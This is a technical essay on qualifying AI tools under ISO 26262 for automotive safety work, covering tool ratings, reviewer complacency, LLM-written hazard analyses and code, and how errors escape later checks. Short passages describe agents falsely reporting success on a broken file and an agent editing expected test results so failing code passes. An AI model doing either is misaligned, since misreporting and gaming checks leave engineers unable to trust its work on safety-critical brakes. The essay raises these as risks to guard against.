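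Di Miscio and Saracino tune the tool for recall (the share of real defects it reports) and accept lower precision (the share of its reports that are correct). Suppose 50 of 1,000 requirements are defective. Tuned for recall, the tool might report 45 of them along with 180 sound requirements, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 20%. Tuned for precision, it might report 30 defective requirements and 10 sound ones, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%. It would then miss 20 defects instead of 5. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that an unnecessary extra review takes little effort and is worthwhile if nobody has reviewed the requirement yet.

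But with four false alarms for every real one, engineers may start to dismiss alarms without much thought, including real ones. They may also believe a false alarm and change a 50-millisecond limit that was correct. The developers use measures such as voting among several models and better prompts to reduce false alarms.

The developers combine the tool's TI2 rating with TD1, which gives TCL1. They justify TD1 with design measures, detection of bad inputs and outputs, workflow guardrails and detection by later activities. TCL1 is their own position and the outcome they expect from the assessment, and the slides do not include an assessor's verdict. Their argument also includes the rule that the tool's findings must never be the sole evidence. In the safety case, human review supports the claim that the requirements are good, and the tool's analysis is only additional support.

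### Whether the reviewer earns TD1

ISO 26262 does not give a percentage for the "high degree of confidence" that TD1 requires. Siemens calls the TD rating subjective and considers it hard for a vendor of chip-design tools to claim TD1 without sufficient evidence. For NVIDIA's tool, TD1 is plausible for malformed inputs and outputs. It is harder to justify for false negatives, because someone has to find the defect after the tool has reported none.

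Voting among models doesn't catch a defect that all of them miss. Programmers and testers work from the defective requirement, so many of their checks won't reveal the defect either. The engineer who reviews the requirement has the best chance of catching it early, but the tool assists that same engineer and has just given them a report with no findings.

A hypothetical example shows the effect on the rating. Engineers working alone find 80 of 100 defective requirements. The tool reports 90 and misses 10, and the engineers correct everything it reports.

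| What the engineers do with the requirements that the tool did not flag | Missed defects they find | Defects that escape | Share of the tool's misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read them as carefully as before | 8 of 10 | 2 | 80% |
| Skim them | 4 of 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Skip them | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0% |

Without the tool, 20 defects would escape, so the project is better off with it in all three cases. TD, however, depends on the last column, so a company can truthfully report that the tool has improved its requirements and still have no grounds for claiming TD1. Even the 80% is optimistic, because the defects a model overlooks may also be harder than average for people to find.

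In a comparable example, ZVEI rates a static analysis tool TD3 and TCL3 if it can miss a certain class of error, such as writing beyond the end of an array, and no other test focuses on that class. NVIDIA's tool is less exposed to this problem because people also review requirements. But they can't repeat everything the tool does, because there are far too many pairs of documents to compare by hand. If two requirements in distant documents contradict each other, the tool may be the only check that compares them, which is the situation ZVEI rates TD3. Slotosch and colleagues' method gives the whole use the worst rating of any potential error.

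The rule about sole evidence partly answers this. If the company's safety case doesn't rely on the comparison across documents, a miss leaves the argument no weaker than it was without the tool. But the rule doesn't determine how carefully people read. Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias and complacency after false negatives among the risks of reviewers. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) raises the same concern about safety analysis in general, where AI assistance could create blind spots that stay hidden until after deployment.

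A company could test whether TD1 is justified by planting known defects in a set of requirements, including some that the tool misses, and comparing engineers who have seen the tool's report with engineers who haven't. If both groups find the missed defects equally often, and often enough, the result supports TD1. The NVIDIA slides contain no such result. A simpler precaution is to have engineers record their own findings before they open the tool's report, although this gives up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

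NVIDIA's proposed order for introducing AI tools also depends on how good the reviewer is. Di Miscio and Saracino want companies to deploy AI reviewers first and AI generators later. A reviewer that can't edit anything creates a risk of overconfidence, whereas a generator can put errors directly into a work product. Once the reviewers work reliably, they can help catch the generators' errors while people supervise both. The developers call this "Human-over-AI-over-AI".

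Starting with AI reviewers makes sense because the existing human review continues while the company learns how the tool behaves. But the reviewer's original classification can't simply carry over to the second stage, when the tool is no longer just giving a second opinion on work that people wrote and reviewed, but is one of the main reasons to expect that a generator's errors will be detected. The errors it misses then matter more, and so does any weakness it shares with the generator. Slotosch and colleagues warned of such common-cause failures long before language models. They noted that two compilers may contain the same commercial component for reading code, so one can't be relied on to expose the other's errors. The problem is greater for two tools built on the same language model, or on models trained on much the same text.

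### A toolchain guarded by conventional checks

Unlike NVIDIA, which keeps people central to the work, Slotosch (2025) proposes a toolchain in which AI tools design the software architecture, write the code and test cases, and carry out reviews. The company classifies every AI tool under ISO 26262 and validates the tools' output with conventional measures, such as static analysis and code coverage. Slotosch expects the toolchain to need only a minimal number of human interventions. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, written for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, presents a mainly theoretical concept, and Slotosch acknowledges the lack of practical experience with it.

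The reasoning behind it becomes clearer in Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications*, an article by the company that Slotosch co-founded. Validas sums up TCL1 as "don't trust the tool; check correctness of outputs." A tool that produces something can stay at TCL1 if a later check will expose its errors. The checking tools typically end up at TCL3, because nothing comes after them, and the company qualifies those. In Slotosch's toolchain, the language model could therefore remain untrusted while the company puts its effort into qualifying the static analyser and the coverage tool. (Validas earns its money from tool qualification, so it has an interest in this conclusion.)

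Checking with a static analyser avoids the weakness of NVIDIA's argument for TD1, because the analyser examines every file in the same way, however good the earlier files were. It also behaves the same way on every run, so engineers can qualify it by established methods.

The drawback is that such tools contain little information about the vehicle. If the requirement specifies 50 milliseconds and the model writes code that waits 500, the static analyser finds no forbidden operation, and the coverage tool can still report that the tests have exercised every branch. Only a test that expects 50 milliseconds will fail. An engineer working from the requirement would write such a test, but if the model generates both the code and the test with the same timing error, the test passes and coverage is still 100%.

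Test coverage of source code can be misleading. Bagnara points out that unit tests that cover all of the C source may cover only 50% to 80% of the compiled machine code, because the compiler rearranges the program and adds branches.

The AI reviewers in Slotosch's toolchain are checking tools, so by Validas's own reasoning they belong at TCL3 unless a later step catches what they miss. Static analysis can't catch a misunderstood requirement, so the company has to qualify the AI reviewer or have a person read the requirement and the test together. That human review is probably one of the interventions that can't be removed.

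*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a more modest arrangement, in which a pipeline runs automated sanity checks on code from a language model before people review it. The checks are meant to reduce the reviewers' effort. Conventional tools remove the plainly bad code, and reviewers spend their time on whether the rest meets the requirements for the brake.

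### Why language models are hard to qualify

Specialists disagree about whether clause 11 is ready for AI. Slotosch's *Using AI Agents in Contract-Based Design*, a talk about agents that write interface definitions and assertions for software, says the existing rules are sufficient to assess an AI agent as a development tool. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from a workshop held by an open-source project on Linux in safety applications, says AI results are probabilistic and fit poorly with the predictability that qualification expects. It concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

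Slotosch is right that a company can classify a language model under the clause today, because classification doesn't depend on how a tool works inside. ELISA's objection is about qualification, and all four qualification methods support it.

**Increased confidence from use** relies on experience with the tool for the same purpose under similar conditions. If a team has used a model for a year with few recorded problems and the vendor then replaces it, the new version may be worse at the team's task even if it is better on average. Siemens, writing about conventional tools, rejects certificates that claim to cover all future versions and says that changes require at least re-examining the reasoning behind the qualification. The record also depends on the team's ability to notice errors, so a year without complaints may mean either that the model made no serious mistakes or that nobody saw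 them.

**Evaluation of the development process** requires knowing how the supplier made the tool. ELISA lists how the AI was trained as an open question, and a car supplier that rents access to a general-purpose model usually can't find out in any detail. Even full access would help less than it does with a compiler, where an evaluator can follow a feature from its specification to its code and tests. Nobody specifies how a language model should treat wheel-speed limits, since that behaviour emerges from training. Siemens's more general objection to process audits is that people don't always follow the process.

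**Validation** is the most direct method, and the table highly recommends it at ASIL D. It faces three separate difficulties with a language model.

When a model's output varies between runs, testers have to repeat each test, which multiplies the work. If the model gets a test wrong in 5% of runs, a single run will show a pass 95% of the time, and the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Bagnara estimates that a proper test suite contains thousands of tests for a program that checks coding rules, and tens of thousands for a compiler. Repeating just 1,000 tests 59 times takes 59,000 runs.

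Someone also has to judge the model's answers. A compiler test has a definite expected result, but there are many good ways to word a requirement. Developers often compare a model's answer with a reference text, using measures such as ROUGE, which counts shared words. If the reference is "The control unit shall treat wheel-speed readings older than 50 milliseconds as missing" and the model writes 500 instead of 50, 12 of the 13 words still match, for a score of 92%. Di Miscio and Saracino warn that traditional measures misjudge such safety-critical details, and they call for several layers of measurement.

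The third difficulty is configuration. According to Bagnara, a tool has to be validated in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration used in production. This is hard even for conventional tools. The C99 standard leaves 112 points for each compiler to decide, which allows more than 5 × 10³³ variants of C. Changing one compiler option can cause a checking program to analyse the wrong variant. For a language model, the configuration includes the model version, the prompt, the settings and the input documents. Many of these change with every request.

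**Development in accordance with a safety standard** is the other method highly recommended in the table at ASIL D. The supplier would need to have built the language model under ISO 26262 or a similar standard. A company that makes a general-purpose model for a billion users has little reason to do so. The standards also assume that developers can trace requirements to specific parts of the design, which engineers can't do with the numerical weights of a neural network.

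A company can reduce some of these problems by running a model with fixed weights on its own computers, so that no vendor can change it, and setting it to always choose the most likely next token. It can also define a narrow use for which tests have clear right answers, such as checking that every time limit has a unit. These measures make validation realistic. However, repeatable answers can still be wrong, and a slight change in the wording of the input can still change the answer.

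For broader uses, the practical alternative is to check the output and argue for TCL1. NVIDIA and Slotosch both do this, in different ways. The safety argument for the tool then depends almost entirely on the TD rating. An assessor who accepts TD1 too readily allows an unqualified tool with a considerable error rate into ASIL D work.

### Where the rules stand

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), states that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. Clause 15 deals with confidence in software tools, but only in those that engineers use to make the AI that runs in the car. It covers a conventional program that trains a pedestrian detector, for example, but not a language model that drafts brake requirements. For the tools that are covered, Validas' guide to the document, *ISO/PAS 8800*, advises applying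 clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 again.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification on functional safety and AI, is more promising. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, the scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, from the June 2026 workshop, reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. TS 22440 is meant to be used alongside each industry's safety standards, so car companies would still need clause 11. The appendix could help them most by specifying what evidence supports TD1 when the main check is a person reading the tool's output.

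ISO is also working on the third edition of ISO 26262. The comment period for the second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* closed on 3 March 2026, and confidence in software tools remains within its scope. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*, from a consultancy, gives this timetable:

| Stage | Expected |
|---|---|
| Second draft | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Draft international standard | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
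| Final draft | First quarter of 2028 |
| Publication | Second quarter of 2028 |

The publication date for version 3 of ISO 26262 has already slipped. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 and named AI among the topics for the update. Omnex lists five gaps for the committees to address, including the validation of machine learning and the handover between car and driver. All five concern the vehicle and its behaviour rather than AI as a development tool.

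The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition is published. If ISO keeps that provision and publishes on schedule, a brake project that starts in 2027 can finish under the 2018 edition and its rules on tools.

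## Activity type: generating, analysing, checking and deciding

ISO 26262 gives an AI tool the same impact rating, TI2, whether it could write a wrong time limit into the brake software or fail to notice one that an engineer wrote. These errors turn up in different places, so people have to look for them in different ways. The work of AI tools falls into four kinds of activity, and each tends to go wrong in its own way:

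| Activity | Typical work | Characteristic error | Brake example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Writing requirements, code or test cases | Inserts a wrong statement | The requirement allows 500 milliseconds instead of 50 |
| Analysing | HARA; fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes | Leaves something out or misrates it | The HARA lacks a hazard, or rates loss of braking as QM |
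| Checking | Reviewing requirements, judging test results | Passes a fault that was already there | The tool raises no alarm about the 500 |
| Deciding | Approving a document, closing a finding, releasing software | Removes a check | An agent closes an engineer's question about the 500 as a duplicate |

The table lists only the typical errors. A model that writes requirements can also omit one, and a model that draws a fault tree can include a cause that does not exist.

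A decision can be wrong without containing a false statement. When the agent closes the question about the 500, no document changes, but the person who would have answered the question never sees it. Wrong rejections are much less dangerous than wrong approvals, because they waste time but leave the later checks in place. Nouri uses this difference in the automated checks that screen AI-written code before people review it, an approach called "generate fast, eliminate fast".

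### Why omissions are hard to see

A reviewer can check a figure such as "500 milliseconds" against the safety goal or ask where it came from. To notice a missing hazard, however, the reviewer has to think of it themselves, which means redoing part of the work the tool was supposed to save. Later documents won't reveal the omission, because a missing hazard has no safety goal and therefore no requirements or tests.

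In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024) had four engineers analyse an automatic emergency brake with an AI tool. The engineers reviewed and corrected the output at each step. The published tables list 19 malfunctions but only 18 hazardous scenarios. No scenario covers braking that stops too late, although another car could run into a vehicle that keeps braking after the danger has passed. The engineers may have removed this scenario on purpose, but a reader can't tell from the final table whether they did or whether everyone overlooked it.

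Readers can't tell from the length of a list whether anything is missing, either. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, used models from five vendors for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The models found between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. Some of this spread may come from differences between the systems, but a reader who had only a list of 45 couldn't tell whether it was complete.

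Their remedy is to let ordinary software create the rows. For every command a controller can give, the program opens four slots, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA. The model has to fill each slot or give a reason why it doesn't apply. This turns many omissions into written statements that a reviewer can question. The same would work for a HARA. The 23 brake functions and seven guidewords of Becker and colleagues give 161 combinations, all of which a program can list.

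The method protects only the steps that the program controls. In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, the model still writes the list of controllers and commands freely. If it omits the command that releases the brakes, the program creates no slots for that command, and the finished table still looks complete.

### How autonomy changes the activity

More autonomy can change a tool's activity type, even if the model stays the same. A tool that only comments on brake requirements is checking. If the team lets it correct the requirements it flags, it is also generating. If engineers then stop reading the requirements it didn't flag, it is also deciding which ones get a human review, even though the team never assigned it that task.

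Sorting tools can also end up making decisions. LASAR, a research tool described in Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety*, uses a language model to divide driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones for a HARA. Engineers are supposed to check that it hasn't excluded anything important. If they are short of time and read only the situations marked relevant, the model has decided which situations the company will analyse.

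A coding agent generates, checks and decides in one loop, because it also judges when its task is finished. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this failed when agents updated models of a vehicle's design. An agent would report success after its intermediate checks had passed, but while assembling the final file it replaced a double colon with a full stop, and the file no longer compiled. A workflow that accepts the agent's report lets the agent decide that the work is done. Cheng and colleagues instead have a conventional program compile the final file and, if compilation fails, return to the last version that passed.

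A company can also reserve the decision for a person. The tool of Tetteh and colleagues won't export an analysis as a PDF or send it by email while its automatic checks report errors. An engineer can override the block, but only by giving a reason, which the tool records. (The checks look for problems such as vague wording and missing links, so an analysis can pass them and still lack a hazard.)

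### How well models analyse hazards

Early studies of AI-written hazard analyses were encouraging but used weak measures. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) built a chain of GPT-4 prompts that turned a description of a vehicle function into a HARA without human help. The model listed malfunctions, invented 20 road layouts, combined the two into hazardous events, rated the severity and wrote safety goals. The researchers called the result a "version zero" for engineers to revise, and they were the only ones who had judged its quality. In the last step, the model also picked 20 representative events, so a reviewer who sees only these can't notice a serious event that the model found but left out.

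In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024), nine outside specialists from three companies reviewed a HARA without knowing that GPT-4 had written it. According to Nouri's later summary, the HARA met most of the ten quality criteria but contained some irrelevant and badly worded requirements, and the experts considered human review absolutely necessary.

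For that test, the researchers chose a function that steers around an obstacle because little about it was public. In a preliminary trial without descriptions of the functions, GPT-4 listed sensible hazards for automatic emergency braking but wrong ones for the steering function. Tests on well-known systems may therefore overestimate how well a model will handle a new one.

This weakens the most impressive result from that year. Abbaspour and colleagues compared their AI-assisted group with four engineers who analysed the same emergency brake by hand. The AI group took 20 hours and reached 100% coverage, while the manual group took 100 hours and reached 80%. However, the system was familiar, the study had only one group of each kind, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted coverage. If coverage was measured against the AI group's own longer list, that group would have scored 100% whatever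 it had missed.

In September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases from real industrial HARAs and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force. Each case describes a situation, including the road, the weather, the speeds and the other people nearby. The models had to describe the hazardous event and then rate exposure, severity and controllability.

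Each model received three solved examples before each case. The models answered directly in one version of the test and wrote out their reasoning first in the other. The table shows the ASIL results. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common ratings equally.

| Measure | Direct answer | Reasoning written out first |
|---|---|---|
| Best macro-F1 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 0.247 (Qwen3.5-122B) |
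| Best share of correct ratings | 41.5% (GPT-5.5) | 53.3% (Qwen3.5-122B) |
| ASIL A to C cases wrongly rated QM, all models | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| ASIL C cases wrongly rated QM, all models | 10.8% | 39.2% |

The last two rows matter most for safety because a QM rating removes the ISO 26262 safety requirements. They also show why the share of correct ratings is a poor guide. QM is common in the data, so a model that assigns it more often can get more cases right while dismissing more real hazards.

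The models were particularly weak at rating controllability. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down from 40 km/h. The experts considered this fairly easy to control (C1), which led to ASIL B, but the model chose C3, which led to ASIL D. That mistake would only make the project more expensive, but a similar mistake in the other direction would make the car less safe. A program with a few fixed rules about speed, road type and distance rated controllability better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

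The models' written descriptions nearly always named the right people at risk, but no model scored above 0.200 out of 1 for how well it described the chain of events in its setting. In a published example, the model left out that the car in front was 33 metres away, which affects whether the driver can avoid a crash. A language model assigned these scores, which agreed closely with safety engineers' judgements on a sample of 180 answers.

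Engineers are not perfectly consistent either. The two who reviewed each SAFARI case agreed on about 90% of the entries, but they were reviewing existing answers, which makes agreement easier than rating from scratch. The cases don't include ASIL D or loss of braking, and stronger models have come out since. Even so, a 14.9% error rate in the dangerous direction is far too high for a team to accept a model's QM ratings without doing its own assessment.

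### Requirements that sound right

A real error rate is harder to find for generated requirements. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 on writing safety requirements for Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. Each of the 58 questions named a component and a known weakness, such as a camera that works poorly in rain. The model answered from its training alone, with passages retrieved from standards and Apollo documents, or with help from agents that chose and summarised the documents first. GPT-3.5 also judged how similar the answers were to requirements written by experts. Over ten runs, all three methods scored about the same.

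The rain example shows that similarity is a poor substitute for correctness. The experts required that poor camera performance not cause the car to misjudge the state of other vehicles or obstacles. The version produced with agents required the car to use other sensors as well, such as radar or lidar. A car could meet this requirement by switching on its radar and still misjudge where the vehicle in front is. The judge gave this version 4.5 out of 5, the same score as the answer from training alone, which was closer to what the experts wanted.

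The agents scored much better on finding relevant material and on whether the answer agreed with it. But in the published example, the agents' summaries are almost identical to the final answer, so agreement between the two means little. No human expert reviewed the requirements in this study.

Cheng and colleagues, some of whom work for the car supplier DENSO, studied changes to existing requirements. When a customer revises a specification, the supplier has to find every change, update the design and test it again. Because real specifications are confidential, the researchers compared two versions of Automotive SPICE, a standard for development processes, each more than 100 pages long. The model missed many changes when given the whole task in a single prompt. Results improved when it took one section of the new version at a time and first found the matching sections in the old one.

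Three open models together found 79% of the relevant old sections. A conventional program then compared the wording and removed unlikely matches. Of the matches that remained, 87% were correct, but the program had also removed a few correct ones, so the system missed more than one in five relevant sections. These figures measure only the search for sections, not how many changes the whole process would miss. But the process can easily miss a change if the search misses a section. For example, if the customer deletes a requirement and no section of the new document leads the model back to the old text, nobody will notice the deletion.

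For each change, the model also has to quote the old and new wording, or mark one of them as absent. A program can check the quotations against the documents and flag changes that look invented, but this check can't detect changes the model fails to report.

### Code that passes the tests

Code is easier to assess because engineers can run it. Nouri describes an experiment in which six models, now old, wrote code for four driving functions. All six produced a working version of the simplest, which brakes according to the car's own speed. Only GPT-4 managed the hardest, which steers around obstacles. Two small models succeeded with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Many public examples of this function exist, and familiarity seems to have helped the models here, as it helped GPT-4 with hazard analysis.

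In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, generate code repeatedly until it passed a series of checks. The task was again adaptive cruise control, this time in C++. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass all the checks before simulation: 2 for the structure of the code, 2 for compiling, 4.3 for coding rules and 8 for unit tests. In simulation, the three finished programs kept the car about 10 metres behind the vehicle in front and stayed within the braking limit of 5 m/s².

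These results show that feedback can turn poor first attempts into code that passes its tests, but not how good the tests are. Ten metres is a reasonable distance in slow traffic, but a car travelling at 100 km/h covers it in 0.36 seconds. The specification also sets a minimum distance that increases with speed, and only a test at higher speed would show whether the code meets it.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will pass the tests. Suppose a wrong program has a 2% chance of passing by luck. If a model submits eight wrong programs, and the chances are independent, there is a 15% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.98⁸). A test suite that is good enough for one careful programmer may therefore be too weak for an agent that can keep submitting programs until one passes.

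The amount of feedback the model receives also matters. Kirchner and Knoll didn't tell the model exactly which unit tests had failed or why, so that it couldn't tailor the code to them. Nouri's later system gave the model a report after each simulation, and the code met 9.2% more test cases as a result. Detailed reports help the model improve the code, but they also let it tailor the code to the tests. A team can provide detailed reports and still check the code independently by keeping a second set of tests that the model never sees.

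### Checking code for safety flaws

AI tools can also look for safety flaws in code. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on three versions of an emergency-braking function, each with a deliberate flaw. A language model translated the code into a sequence of events. A conventional program then checked the sequence against fixed rules, for example that braking must come after the camera has detected a pedestrian. The table shows how often the method exposed the flaw in ten runs.

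| Flaw | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The car accelerates when it detects a pedestrian | 9 | 7 |
| The car waits for a signal from a lidar sensor it doesn't have | 9 | 8 |
| The car brakes before it detects a pedestrian | 10 | 8 |

With only ten runs, a score of 9 is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. All three programs were faulty, so the experiment didn't measure how often the method would raise false alarms about good code. The researchers had also written rules that fitted these flaws, and the method would always miss a flaw that no rule covers.

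The division of labour is sensible because the rule checker always applies the rules in the same way. But it checks only the model's description of the code. If the code brakes too early and the description gives the usual order, with detection before braking, the checker won't flag the error. Running the model several times and investigating any alarm would catch many random mistakes of this kind, but not a mistake that the model repeats in every run.

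### When one model writes both the code and its tests

Tests are useful because they give a second reading of the requirement. That benefit largely disappears when the same model writes the code and the tests.

For example, the age of a wheel-speed reading, which is limited to 50 milliseconds, should be measured from the moment the sensor takes the reading. If a model writes code that measures it from the moment the control unit receives the reading, the code will treat a reading that spent 80 milliseconds on a congested network as new and accept it. If the model also writes the tests based on the same mistake, they will pass.

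The chance that such a mistake gets through is the chance that the code misreads the requirement multiplied by the chance that the test then contains the same misreading. In this invented example, the programmer misreads 5% of requirements:

| Who writes the tests | Chance that the test repeats the misreading | Faults that pass per 1,000 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else, working independently | 5% | 2.5 |
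| The model that wrote the code | 80% | 40 |

The figure for independent work is optimistic, because an unclear requirement can mislead two people in the same way. No automotive study appears to have measured the figure for a model that tests its own code. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose workflow derives both the new design and the new tests from one list of changed requirements. If the list omits a change, neither the design nor the tests include it, so the tests pass despite the omission.

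A model can also weaken the tests without misunderstanding anything. If it writes them after reading the code, it may only record what the code does. An agent with permission to edit both the code and the tests can make a failing test pass by changing the expected result. Teams can prevent this by having the tests written from the requirement alone and denying the coding agent permission to change them.

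Mutation testing, a common way to judge the quality of tests, doesn't reveal an error that the code and its test share. Engineers make small deliberate changes to the code and see whether the tests fail. If the code and the test both wrongly use 500 milliseconds, changing the code to 600 makes the test fail, so the test appears to be good even though it checks for the wrong value. Someone has to compare the test with the requirement, and should ideally write down the expected result before seeing the model's output.

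### Whether drafting is safer than checking

Specialists disagree about whether AI poses more risk when it drafts safety work or when it checks it. Many people would consider drafting low-risk, because an engineer reviews the draft, and checking high-risk, because a missed fault leaves no trace. Nouri considers hazard analysis and code generation feasible uses with human review, but not safety argumentation, where engineers have their last opportunity to notice missing evidence. Otten and colleagues, by contrast, rate a requirements checker as lower risk than a requirements generator, and NVIDIA's engineers want companies to introduce AI reviewers before AI generators.

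The claim that drafting is safer is most convincing for code, where a reviewer can see a wrong line and independent tests can expose it. The claim is weak for a HARA, because a reviewer can correct a hazard in the draft much more easily than notice one that is missing. A safety case has the same problem, because a model can turn the available evidence into a fluent argument that makes it harder to notice that nobody ran one of the tests. If managers approve the release on the strength of a model's summary of the evidence, the model has done much of the deciding, even though summarising seems like harmless drafting.

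Checking is risky mainly when people cut back their own review because of it. How people work with a tool therefore matters at least as much as whether it drafts or checks:

| AI activity | Safer arrangement | Riskier arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting code | Someone else writes tests from the requirement | The same model writes the tests |
| Drafting a HARA | Engineers list hazards before they see the draft | Engineers only correct the draft |
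| Checking requirements | The full human review continues | People read only what the tool flags |
| Summarising test results | The person who approves the release checks the original logs | The summary is the only basis for approval |

The safer arrangements take longer. In the comparison by Abbaspour and colleagues, the AI group finished 80 hours sooner than the manual group, but a team that did the whole analysis both ways would save none of that time. A faster compromise is for engineers to spend the first few hours listing hazards on their own, then compare their list with the model's and rate every hazard themselves. They would still have the model's help with wording and paperwork.

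## Project phase: which later checks can still catch an error

Eskube's draft proposes that a use of AI becomes more critical as a project approaches release. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI tools sometimes put errors into work products, or miss errors that are already there.
2. Later checks catch some of these errors.
3. Fewer checks remain near release.
4. The same error is therefore more likely to escape if a tool makes it late.

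Models in the test by Wu and colleagues often rated real hazards QM, which strongly supports the first premise. Two recalls show why the second premise includes the word "some". In October 2026, Toyota recalled 30,978 plug-in hybrid RAV4s because the software that controls their electric motors may not start properly, which can cut the power at high speed. According to Daily Voice's *Sudden Power Loss Risk From Software Glitch Prompts Toyota Recall* (2026), the investigation began after a report from Japan, when Toyota had already been building the affected cars for more than ten months. A month later, Stellantis recalled more than 80,000 pickups over a software defect in the antilock brakes, as Gunn (2026) reports in *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software*. Nothing suggests that AI tools caused either fault, but everyone who reviewed, tested and validated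 the vehicles missed both.

The third premise follows from the order of work in the V-model. For each step, this table lists the later checks that can typically still catch an error made there. "Final assessment" means the independent confirmation measures before release.

| Where the AI tool makes the error | Checks that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| HARA and safety goals | HARA review, then all the checks in the next row | 9 |
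| Safety requirements | Requirements review, design review, code review, static analysis, unit tests, integration tests, safety validation, final assessment | 8 |
| Design | Design review, code review, static analysis, unit tests, integration tests, safety validation, final assessment | 7 |
| Code | Code review, static analysis, unit tests, integration tests, safety validation, final assessment | 6 |
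| Integration tests | Review of the tests and results, safety validation, final assessment | 3 |
| Safety validation | Review of the results, final assessment | 2 |
| Safety case | Final assessment | 1 |
| Correction after the final assessment | Only the checks that the team repeats | 0 or more |

The number of later checks should include only those that people actually carry out, and the project plan may not show which those are. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002), in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, reconstructed a small safety-critical software project from the dates on its documents and from meetings with the developers. The plan described a single pass through development, but the team went through the whole cycle twice because the client changed the requirements.

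### The escape formula

Bloomfield and Guerra describe development as a series of barriers. Each phase adds faults, and each review or test removes a share of them. Every barrier has separate detection rates for requirements, design and code faults, because a unit test that finds most coding faults may find hardly any faults in the requirements. For the errors of one AI tool, a simplified version of their model is enough:

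E = c + (1 − c) × Π(1 − d)

E is the escape probability, and c is the share of errors that no remaining check could reveal, even if people carried it out well. The letter d is a check's chance of catching an error it could reveal, and Π means that the values of 1 − d for all remaining checks are multiplied together.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 errors, 10% of them are undetectable by any later check (c = 0.1), and each of the four remaining checks catches 60% of the detectable errors that reach it (d = 0.6). The 100 undetectable errors all escape. The first check leaves 360 of the other 900, the second leaves 144, the third 58 and the fourth 23. In total, 123 errors escape, or about 12%.

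The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. All the inputs are invented, and d is 0.6 throughout.

| Share of errors that no remaining check can see (c) | Four checks remain | One check remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 70% |

In the first row, the late error is about 16 times as likely to escape as the early one. In the second row, where only one error in ten is beyond the reach of the checks, it is less than four times as likely. Extra checks can't catch those errors either, so E never falls below c.

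A d of 0.6 is moderate. Bloomfield and Guerra calculated upper bounds for the checks in their project that ranged from 0.29 for one round of design and code review to 0.91 for the customer's review. The formula's larger weakness is that it treats all visible errors as equally easy to catch, so it overstates how well a long series of later checks protects an early use of AI. If half of the errors are easy, with a d of 0.9, and half are hard, with a d of 0.3, the average is still 0.6 and a single check still lets 40% through. But four checks let 12% through instead of 2.6%, because the errors that survive the first check are mostly hard ones, which the later checks are also likely to miss.

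Under the formula, the number of faults a team finds is also a poor guide to how many escape. With c at 0, four checks with a d of 0.6 find 974 errors out of 1,000 and miss 26. If d drops to 0.5, they find 938, only 4% fewer, but miss 63. Bloomfield and Guerra saw the same effect in their model. If reviewers become a little less careful after a team introduces an AI tool, the fault statistics will probably still look normal.

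### Errors that later tests cannot see

Most later tests compare the product with its requirements, so a product can pass them all even if a requirement is wrong or missing. This is the main objection to the argument that early errors are less critical because more checks remain to catch them.

This section goes through the checks one by one for two versions of the same mistake. In the first, a model writes a requirement that allows 500 milliseconds instead of 50. In the second, the requirement correctly allows 50, but a model writes code that waits 500.

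| Check | What it compares | Wrong requirement | Wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | Requirement with safety goal | Can reveal it | Takes place too early |
| Design review | Design with requirement | Blind | Takes place too early |
| Code review | Code with requirement | Blind | Can reveal it |
| Static analysis | Code with general coding rules | Blind | Blind |
| Unit tests | Code with requirement | Blind | Can reveal it |
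| Integration tests | Assembled system with requirements | Blind | Can reveal it |
| Safety validation | Vehicle with safety goals | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
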